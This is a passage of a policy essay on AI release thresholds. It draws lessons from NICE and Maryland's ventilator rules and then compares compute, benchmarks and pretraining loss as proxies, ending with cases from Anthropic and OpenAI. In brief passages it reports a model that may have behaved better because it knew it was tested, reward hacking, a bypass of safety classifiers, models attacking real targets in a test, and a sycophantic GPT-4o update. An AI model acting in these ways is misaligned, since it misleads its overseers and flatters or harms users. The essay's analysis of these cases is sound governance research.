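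Members of NICE's Citizens Council met for two or three days at a time, heard from experts and discussed a question NICE had set. They had no say over individual drugs. *NICE proposals for citizens council condemned by patients* (Gulland, 2002) reported that critics were already calling the council a "toothless tiger". Haslam (2016) explains in *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements* that NICE published each report for comment and then passed it to its board, which decided how to use the findings. Xiyue recommends much the same division of work for AI.

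In 2006, NICE asked its Citizens Council about the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in immediate danger whatever the cost. In the council's report, *Rule of rescue* (2006), 21 of 27 members wanted NICE to make exceptions for some desperate cases, and six opposed any exception. But in its 2008 guidance, NICE declined to adopt a separate rule of rescue. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care* (Shah, Cookson and colleagues, 2011) quotes NICE's reason, which was that it also had to consider anonymous patients who may have nobody to argue for them. That is a serious argument, and because NICE published it, people could at least see why NICE had not done what most of the council wanted.

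In November 2008, NICE asked the council more broadly when NICE should recommend a treatment that costs more than the usual range. The NICE Citizens Council's *Departing from the threshold* (2008) reports that two of the 29 members present said never, and the other 27 voted on a list of possible reasons. Twenty-four accepted saving a life as a reason, 22 accepted treating children, and 21 accepted treating an extremely severe illness. Only ten accepted extending life, and none accepted the persuasiveness of the people asking.

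These votes showed which reasons mattered but not how much, so a committee could not learn from them whether to pay £35,000 or £60,000 per QALY to save a child. The council acknowledged this uncertainty. *Citizens at the Centre*, a book about the council's early meetings, concludes that NICE found uses for the first four reports, but that anyone looking in them for citizens' values "set out and reconciled" would be disappointed.

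### How NICE's exceptions overtook its principles

NICE drew on the council's work for *Social value judgements*, a document it published in 2005 and revised in 2008. The revised version required committees to keep all guidance consistent with its principles, but these left much to the committees' judgment. For example, one principle required committees to consider fairness as well as cost but did not specify how to balance them. Charlton found that the committees took the document seriously and still had considerable freedom to judge each case.

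They had used such freedom before the document existed. In 2001, a committee recommended riluzole for motor neurone disease at an estimated £34,000 to £43,500 per QALY, after considering the severity of the disease and patients' short life expectancy. Once the principles were written down, outsiders could use them to challenge a committee's decision. In 2008, NICE recommended a drug combination for mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by working with asbestos, although the estimated cost was £34,500 per QALY. A local health authority appealed, alleging that the committee had favoured these patients because of how they fell ill, contrary to NICE's own principles. The appeal panel dismissed the complaint, accepting that the committee had recommended the drugs because it expected greater benefits and lower costs than the estimate assumed.

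NICE changed the rules more drastically in January 2009, two months after the council's vote. It had rejected several drugs for late-stage cancer the year before, and patients and politicians had protested. Its new end-of-life rule let committees give extra weight to treatments likely to add at least three months of life for small groups of patients who normally had less than 24 months to live. Charlton says this in effect raised the limit to £50,000 per QALY. By April, committees had considered nine cancer treatments under the rule, and they eventually recommended three. One was the kidney cancer drug sunitinib, which cost about £50,000 per QALY. To bring that figure down to £30,000, the committee had to value the health gains about 70% more highly than usual.

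NICE's special rule favoured life-extending treatment for dying patients, whose cause had attracted the protests. Only ten of the council's 27 voting members had accepted life extension as a reason to pay more. The rule did not completely contradict the council, since 21 members had accepted severity of illness as a reason, and many dying patients are also extremely severely ill. But Shah and colleagues found no clear case in which a committee gave extra weight to health gains from treating severe illnesses that were not terminal.

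In 2011, after criticism over a drug for a rare childhood cancer, NICE changed how it valued benefits that arrive many years later. It consulted the council several months after the change. The members gave qualified support but were reluctant to write a definitive list of cases in which the new method should apply.

The council's last report, on the use of anonymised care records, is dated November 2015 in NICE's list. NICE does not appear to have given a public reason for ending the meetings. In March 2016, Haslam, who chaired NICE, still described the council as active and said its findings were helping to update *Social value judgements*. Instead of updating that document, NICE replaced it in January 2020. Charlton (2021) compared the two texts in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* and found that the share of the text about procedure rose from 15% in the 2008 edition to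 45% in the replacement, while the share about the grounds for decisions fell from 50% to 32%. The new document did not mention the end-of-life rule.

NICE now runs a programme called NICE Listens, which it says is easier than the council to adapt to different topics and timescales. Its first two projects, on health inequalities and environmental sustainability, still took about five or six months each.

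The 2008 principles remained in force for more than eleven years, much longer than any AI developer's framework has existed. But NICE could change its decisions without repealing them, by adding narrower rules for committees to follow in the most disputed cases. If citizens wrote only the broad principles for AI, a developer could do the same.

### Maryland's ventilator forums

Maryland asked the public before anyone had drafted a rule. Between May 2012 and May 2014, researchers held 15 half-day forums with 324 people across the state. Eight forums were for the general public and seven were for health and disaster workers, who met separately so that their expertise would not sway everyone else. The researchers recruited through advertisements and local networks because they could not afford random sampling. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018)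 describes the method. Participants imagined a severe influenza pandemic with too few ventilators. They read a briefing, discussed six principles in groups of five to nine, questioned a panel of experts and completed surveys before and after.

The table gives the views of all participants after discussion on how often doctors should use each principle.

| Give priority to | Often or always | Never or rarely |
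|---|---|---|
| Those most likely to survive the illness | 71% | 8% |
| Those likely to live longest afterwards | 56% | 16% |
| Those most useful to others in the pandemic | 48% | 21% |
| Those who have lived through fewer stages of life | 30% | 28% |
| Those who came first | 21% | 48% |
| Winners of a lottery | 4% | 82% |

Biddison and colleagues published no matching figures from before the discussion, so their paper does not show how deliberation affected support for these principles. They did report a change on a harder question, whether doctors should ever take a ventilator from one patient who needs it and give it to another. After the discussion, 63% said yes, 22% said no and 15% were unsure. About half of those who answered both surveys, 122 people, had changed their minds, but the paper does not report which way.

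Black and white participants also differed in ways the overall percentages didn't show. After adjusting for factors such as age, sex and location, Black participants' odds of wanting doctors to often or always consider who would live longest were about a third of white participants' odds. Their odds of favouring first come, first served were more than twice as high as white participants'. A rule based on long-term survival can count against people whose health is worse because they are poor or have had less access to care.

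Two expert groups turned the findings into recommendations in 2015. The resulting rule, *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* (Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2017), appeared in August 2017, more than five years after the first forum. It gives each patient one to four points for the risk of dying soon. For adults, these points are based on the SOFA score, which measures how badly the organs are failing. A patient whose other illnesses are likely to cause death within a year gets three more. The patient with the lowest total has priority. Age matters only in a tie, so a 52-year-old with two points gets a ventilator before a 24-year-old with three. The document mistakenly gives the highest possible total as five instead of seven.

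The drafters followed the survey only in part. They restricted the penalty for poor long-term prospects to the most serious illnesses, to avoid adding to existing disadvantage. They left out usefulness to others as a criterion, which participants had struggled to define. They also allowed a lottery to settle remaining ties, though it was the least popular principle. But when two patients have the same score and age, any method other than chance would need a further reason to prefer one.

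A triage officer other than the patient's own doctor was to apply the rule. Patients could not appeal decisions about who got an available ventilator, because others might die during the delay. They could appeal a decision to take away a ventilator they were already using. A committee separate from the triage team would hear the appeal, but patients could argue only that the officer had misapplied the rule, not that the rule itself was wrong.

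### The test that came with COVID-19

Maryland does not appear to have activated the 2017 framework, which required an order from the governor. Hospitals were still preparing for a possible shortage well into the pandemic. The Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network, or MHECN (2021), recommended a later version for use if demand exceeded supply across the state. Talks on a single framework for all hospitals continued into 2022, according to MHECN (2022), so five years of public and expert work had not produced a settled rule by the time the state might have needed one.

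States that started later had even less time to consult. Wisconsin's Ventilator Allocation Advisory Workgroup held seven meetings in the first week of April 2020, one of them an online focus group, and suggested seeking wider community feedback after the guidelines came out. Maryland's officials, by contrast, knew before the emergency that many people objected to taking a ventilator from a patient.

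The forums had used influenza as their model, although the framework's drafters also mentioned coronaviruses as a possible cause of a pandemic. Some of the framework's details would have suited COVID-19 poorly. A patient whose score had not improved after 120 hours was to receive an extra point and lose priority, but many COVID-19 patients needed a ventilator for well over a week. Doctors also found that the SOFA score was a poor predictor of which of these patients would die. The framework also assumed that hospitals would have enough staff to run the ventilators, but hospitals were often short of staff.

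The drafters had prepared for such surprises. A state committee could change the scoring for every hospital as evidence came in, as long as the change served the goal of saving the most patients. Specialists could have corrected the measurements without changing the public's main priority. A standing rule for AI could similarly let a body outside the company update the tests.

Disabled people raised a different objection to such plans. By May 2020, 26 American states had public guidelines on ventilators, and 11 of those guidelines excluded adults with certain conditions altogether. After complaints to the federal health department's civil rights office, Alabama agreed in April 2020 not to use an older plan that described people with severe intellectual disabilities as poor candidates for ventilators. Pennsylvania dropped criteria that gave people lower priority for having particular disabilities,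 and required doctors to assess each patient individually. In Maryland, the talks that led to the 2022 framework included DRM, apparently the advocacy organisation Disability Rights Maryland.

The Maryland forums might not have caught this problem. Biddison and colleagues list participants' age, race, religion, income and politics, but not whether they were disabled. Even a representative forum could back a rule that violates a minority's rights. For the same reason, an assembly's proposed rules for AI would need a legal review before developers had to apply them.

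### Four comparisons with AI

| | NICE | Maryland | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the cases | New drugs, but the same unit of benefit and the same basic cost range from 2004 to at least 2019 | Many similar patients, until a new disease changes their prospects | New models can have abilities that nobody has tested |
| Quality of measurement | Clinical trials, sometimes short or without a comparison group | Standard clinical measurements that predict survival imperfectly | Proxies, such as written questions about weapons |
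| Who applies the rule | An independent committee | A triage officer who is not treating the patient | Usually the developer |
| Means of appeal | A panel that hears complaints about a committee's decision | A rapid review, only for patients about to lose a ventilator | Usually none for the public |

The medical rules had conditions at least as favourable as those for AI on all four points, but they still had problems. NICE kept its cost range but added exceptions under public pressure. Maryland had a detailed scoring system, but parts of it suited the wrong disease. AI developers should expect to revise their rules more often than NICE or Maryland.

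Rationing medical care is least comparable to releasing an AI model when the evidence is unclear. A hospital with one ventilator and two patients has no safe default, because treating one means refusing the other. A developer in doubt about a model can usually delay it. People then lose the model's benefits for a while, but nobody has to choose which of them will be exposed to the danger. This makes it easier to put the burden of proof on the developer than on either patient.

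Medical rules are also easier to correct than rules for releasing AI. A hospital can soon see whether patients with low scores survive more often than patients with high ones. If a developer releases a model and no catastrophe follows, the threshold may have been right, or the developer may have been lucky. One safe release is very little evidence of whether a rule meant to prevent a one-in-a-million event works.

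Since 2006, NICE has assessed many drugs mainly on evidence from the manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in the result. AI developers likewise supply the test results for their own models. But an outside academic group reviews the manufacturer's evidence, and a separate committee decides whether the health service should pay for the drug.

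## Can a measurement stand in for a dangerous capability?

NICE could compare one new drug with another because it measured every drug's benefit in the same unit. AI developers have no accepted unit for how dangerous a model is. A company with two weeks to decide on a release needs a proxy that it can measure quickly and that usually rises with the danger. Legislators have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training, and developers have mostly chosen tests of what a model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another proxy, how well a model predicts text.

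### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers often estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens the model learns from (words or pieces of words), then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer knows both figures before training starts, so the estimate doesn't require agreement on what the model will be able to do.

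This imaginary model would fall just inside the EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk, which begins at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a threshold ten times higher, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Under these laws, the threshold helps determine which developers have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework, rather than whether a company may release a model.

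On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and said that relying on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, notes that the disclosed totals cover all stages of training. One reply points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

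Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold tenfold for large developers, to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would cover more of its own models. But in Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, after about 25 months a developer could achieve with 10<sup>25</sup> operations what used to take 10<sup>26</sup>, and legislators would have to cut the number again.

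Two models trained with the same total number of operations can also differ greatly in ability, because developers train in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for solving problems, and an operation used this way may add more ability than one used for further pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the group's capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, though the timing alone doesn't prove the cause.

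A threshold on training computation doesn't count the computation used to run the model afterward. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of writing a working piece of attack code in one attempt, and the attacker can check automatically whether the code works. If the attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%, while the training computation stays the same.

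### Capability tests and the zone of ambiguity

A capability test comes closer to what people are worried about, since it examines the finished model. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Benchmarks become less informative as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI illustrates this with MMLU, a test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. A threshold at 60% would have separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, but it wouldn't separate GPT-4 from newer models.

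Developers can also run slower tests that resemble the danger more closely, comparing novices who have a model's help with novices who don't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a version in which the novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack.

In biology, Anthropic found that neither quick tests nor a long laboratory trial could settle how much risk its models posed. It described this "zone of ambiguity" in February 2026, when it explained why it was rewriting its policy. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

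Even a perfectly run trial can give an ambiguous result. Suppose 9 of 30 novices complete the laboratory steps with a model's help, and 3 of 30 complete them without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the margin of error is also about 20 points, so the model might make almost no difference or might add 40 points. A bigger trial would narrow the range, but the organisers would have to find and supervise more volunteers.

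Delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a trial shows that a model gives dangerous help, its more capable successors probably do too, and the developer can act on that at once. But a finding of no danger applies only to the model the volunteers used. With a major release every two months, the model tested in a six-month trial would be three releases old by the end.

Anthropic added safeguards despite its doubt. But it had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, and it concluded that its uncertainty weakened its case.

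### How well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the start of the sentence and records the probability it assigned to the word that actually comes next. The tester does this for every token in a text, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages the results and reverses the sign:

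log-perplexity = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*

perplexity = e<sup>log-perplexity</sup>

Here *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. Suppose a model assigns 25% to "really", 50% to "like" and 80% to "chocolate". The logarithms are −1.386, −0.693 and −0.223, so the log-perplexity is about 0.77 and the perplexity about 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely words. Lower values are better. In the debate below, "loss" means log-perplexity.

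Du (2024) found evidence that loss can indicate a model's abilities. Models of different sizes with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, and some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a particular level. But this held for models with the same training data, design and way of splitting text into tokens, and companies change all three.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued for making perplexity a shared measure that could inform safety standards. The essay gave the company's own figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The proposal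 is an if-then commitment with a numerical trigger. Developers would each adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

Loss has some advantages as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities. It covers a broad range of abilities in one figure and, unlike MMLU, has no ceiling that models soon reach. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts, while it is still easy to hold a model back.

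Pretraining loss can fall quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, in which the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's unreleased November model had reached 0.732. From there, reaching 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the newer pace and about 17 at the older one. An assembly that needed six months to approve a limit at 0.70 could find that OpenAI had already passed it.

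### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

To show this, Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. Anthropic's version relies mostly on the company's own tests, according to the profile *Epoch AI*, so its scores are not comparable with the public index. The figures below come from two accounts of Kaplan's article, one by 机器之心 and the other in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only within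 a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses in the same data, although almost three years separated them.

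Kaplan sums up the problem by saying that loss tends to show the least a model can do, not the most. That is a serious weakness in a safety limit, which is meant to assure people that permitted models are not too capable. But the objection is strongest against a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki had proposed using other measurements as well.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make a model's pretraining loss look worse than it should. For example, they could adjust the last part of pretraining, or leave the test data in a format the model handles badly, without harming the final product. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a company would lose almost nothing. To lower a score on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse model or lie. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model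 that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is.

The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, Kaplan gave misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, for four models that entered the later stages of training together. The scores fell with size, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's caveat that Fable 5.2 also scored highest for recognising when it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it knew it was being observed.

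There is also a risk on the other side, because models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Four models from one company are too few to settle which danger is greater.

Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on loss would miss, using 19 models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's public index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. If this also held for the leading companies' models, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to focus entirely on the later stages. Halving the speed might still be worthwhile,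 but it would be much less than the public expected if they had approved the cap to stop progress.

### Governance misspecification

Governance misspecification occurs when the proxy in a rule stops tracking the rule's purpose, which can happen without anyone cheating. For example, companies trained capable models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to save money, which made that threshold a less reliable sign of capability. Cheating makes the problem worse, and so does a rule that changes what companies do, as a cap on pretraining might.

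A rule the public has approved can come to allow more risk even if nobody amends it. Suppose an assembly decides how capable a model may be without extra safeguards, and the drafters translate this into a limit on loss. If models with the same loss become about seven points more capable each year, then after two years the rule permits models about fourteen points more capable than the assembly intended.

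Drafters could tighten the limit every year to compensate, much as governments adjust pensions for inflation. But they would need a reliable index of capability, and benchmarks become less informative over time. They might also adjust the limit in the wrong direction. METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models began falling several times faster in 2026, while capability scores did not accelerate to match. During that period, a fixed limit on loss could have become stricter than the assembly intended.

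A safer rule would include its purpose alongside the number and specify what evidence should prompt a review. For a compute threshold, that evidence could be a model that scores as well as the covered models but used less computation than the threshold. The developer would then have to test that model as if it had exceeded the threshold, at least until somebody corrected the number.

### A common threshold for every developer

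Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but combine it with a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures. Each company could still set a different threshold.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, though a company could set a stricter threshold for itself. For cyberattacks, the paper starts from expected harm, which is the number of attempts in a year times the chance that each succeeds times the damage from a success. The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it.

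Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and do $1 million of damage each time they succeed. The expected harm is $200 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the harm becomes $450 million, so the model adds $250 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for who can use the model. If releasing it only to selected partners cuts the added harm to a tenth, the model adds $25 million.

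An assembly could set the limit on added harm without knowing anything about hacking. With a limit of $100 million a year, the company in this example could give the model to its partners but not to the public.

The real inputs are much less certain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model increased that by 1%, it would add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. They use their own judgment to set the number of attacks, the chances of success and the effect of restricting access, and they offer these values only as illustrations. Their best public evidence of a model's ability comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which does not directly measure how often real attacks would succeed.

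For biological weapons, they find too little evidence to propose any number. For automated AI research, they drop expected harm and ask whether a model breaks the earlier trend in the rate of progress. The method therefore works best where attacks are common enough to count, and worst for rare catastrophes like the one in Karnofsky's original example.

A common threshold would make it harder for a company to gain an advantage by measuring leniently, provided that its competitors accepted the same terms. But the threshold could still rest on a poor proxy for the dangerous capability, and if every developer relied on that proxy, its failure would affect all of them at once.

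### Combining doubtful evidence

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that many current thresholds depend only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios. They want a method that can use several kinds of evidence and show how uncertain the result is, and they recommend Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, such as an attacker's skill, a model's test results and the chance that an attack succeeds, with probabilities attached to the links. When there is new evidence about one variable, software updates the others.

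A very small version shows why Anthropic's quick biology tests settled so little. Suppose specialists begin with a 20% chance that a model gives dangerous help. A dangerous model would pass the quick test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 60% of the time. After a pass, the chance of danger is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 28%

The model's pass barely changed the estimated chance that it is dangerous, because most harmless models would pass too. If a laboratory trial gave a worrying result for 70% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, a worrying result would raise that chance to 58%, and a reassuring one would lower it to 13%.

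A standing rule could use these figures before the trial ends. If it required safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeded 25%, the developer would have to add them after the quick test and could remove them after a reassuring trial. If the cut-off were 50%, the developer could release the model without safeguards while waiting for the trial's results. The choice of cut-off is a suitable question for a mini-public because it depends on how much doubt people are willing to accept. It also expresses the burden of proof as a number.

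An outside body should set the probabilities before the results come in, because a developer that estimated them itself could bring a model below the cut-off by assuming that harmless models pass the quick test a little more often. Levy and Perl want someone other than the developer to set the acceptable failure rate for the same reason. Jackson and colleagues chose phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or money, for their case study. Phishing is common, so investigators can compare estimates with what happens. Estimates for a pandemic that nobody has yet caused would depend far more on the specialists' first guess.

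The diagram itself can also go out of date. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort money from 17 organisations in a month, while still directing the work closely. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations by itself. A network designed around the first case might have included a human operator's time and attention as a limit on the number of attacks. Someone would have had to notice that this limit no longer applied and redraw the diagram, because better estimates of the existing variables would not have corrected the error.

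## How often have written rules missed what new models could do?

A developer can test a model thoroughly and find a danger that the written rules don't cover. Nobody can say how often this happens, because companies don't publish lists of their release decisions and the rules that governed them. The evidence therefore comes from a few well-documented cases. The most important is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

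### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It set thresholds for four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. It had no threshold for cyberattacks. Earlier versions had mentioned cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment", although GovAI notes that they were never a formal category. The new policy gave no reason for dropping them. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have decided they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The policy defines catastrophic risks as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and a wave of hacking could cost billions of dollars without being nearly that severe.

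On the day the policy took effect, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview. In tests, the model needed little human help to find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and to write working attacks. One test used crashes from an old version of Firefox with some of its normal defences removed. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned such flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview did so reliably. Outside testers found that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours.

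Anthropic limited the model to organisations that maintain important software and let them use it only for cybersecurity. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) puts their number at about 150. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic said that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

### Did the rule fail, or did judgment work?

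In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz finds it alarming that the policy did not catch a danger this serious, and somewhat reassuring that Anthropic withheld the model anyway. Mowshowitz thinks the public's safety ultimately depends on whether the company can be trusted to use good sense, since a company that has it will act even without a rule, and a rule won't protect the public from one that doesn't.

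There is a good case that the rule failed, because other companies had foreseen the danger. OpenAI, for example, had tracked cybersecurity in its framework since 2023. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic already knew about Mythos when it issued the policy. The company did expect the model to have very strong general abilities, but that is different from knowing how good it would be at hacking.

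The case for judgment is that Anthropic never meant the policy to cover every serious risk, and addressed others through its usage policy and research. On 2 April, five days before it announced the decision, Anthropic also amended the policy to make clear that it could pause development whenever it saw fit. A simple rule against deploying such a model would also have kept it from the organisations that could use it to repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

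The failure of the rule matters more for public deliberation, because a citizens' assembly that had spent six months approving the February policy would have had no influence over whether Anthropic released Mythos Preview. And a company that is free to pause may not do so next time.

Anthropic amended the policy three more times by July, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has no threshold for cyberattacks. In August, a commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that cyberattacks had no chapter in the company's latest risk assessment, yet accounted for more of the changes in it than any other subject. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with their normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets online.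 Anthropic counted these incidents under the risk from misaligned AI, and mostly because of them, it raised its rating for that risk from "very low" to "low".

### How comparable models reached the public

On 9 June, 63 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic released a public model called Claude Fable 5. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026) reported that its safeguards barred use in risky areas such as cybersecurity. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) reported that they also covered biology. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only by invitation, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The difference was that the public version's classifiers blocked more requests.

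Somebody soon found a way around those classifiers, which led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models were available again by 1 July, and that a new classifier stopped that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's policy requires classifiers for chemical and biological weapons to be at least as robust as its first ones. It has no such requirement for hacking, so the company had to decide for itself how reliable the hacking classifiers had to be.

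OpenAI reached a similar result with its Astra model, but it did have a written threshold. Its April 2025 framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, roughly, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, the company slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out such abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). In September, it announced a broad release but kept the strongest cyber functions for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

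This is the clearest success among the cases. OpenAI wrote the threshold well before Astra existed, and acted on it before being sure that Astra had crossed it. But the framework didn't make clear how much training could continue, so the threshold was more useful for alerting OpenAI to a possible problem than for guiding its response.

Both companies eventually offered the public a restricted model and gave a small, selected group access to stronger hacking abilities. OpenAI's threshold made more difference before release, when it led the company to restrict its own work on the model. It also let outsiders know in advance that such a model would require a response. But OpenAI could already learn from the example of Mythos Preview, and might have been careful without a threshold.

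Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was another success for a threshold written early. The company had foreseen the right danger and made the right decision, but it did not fully carry out that decision for eleven months. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate the models' replies. This affected 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, and the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

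### A flattering update and a missing category

OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy in April 2025. It told models not to flatter users or agree with them just to please them, but it did not cover the decision to release a model. On 25 April, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

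OpenAI explained in May that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, so the testers' doubts did not meet any criterion that could block the update, and managers went with the favourable results. OpenAI called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

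Ten days before that update, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the categories in its safety framework. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI tracked how well models could change people's beliefs, and could not release any model that still rated "high" after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o "medium" in 2024, one level below "high". From April 2025, the company dealt with persuasion through its Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

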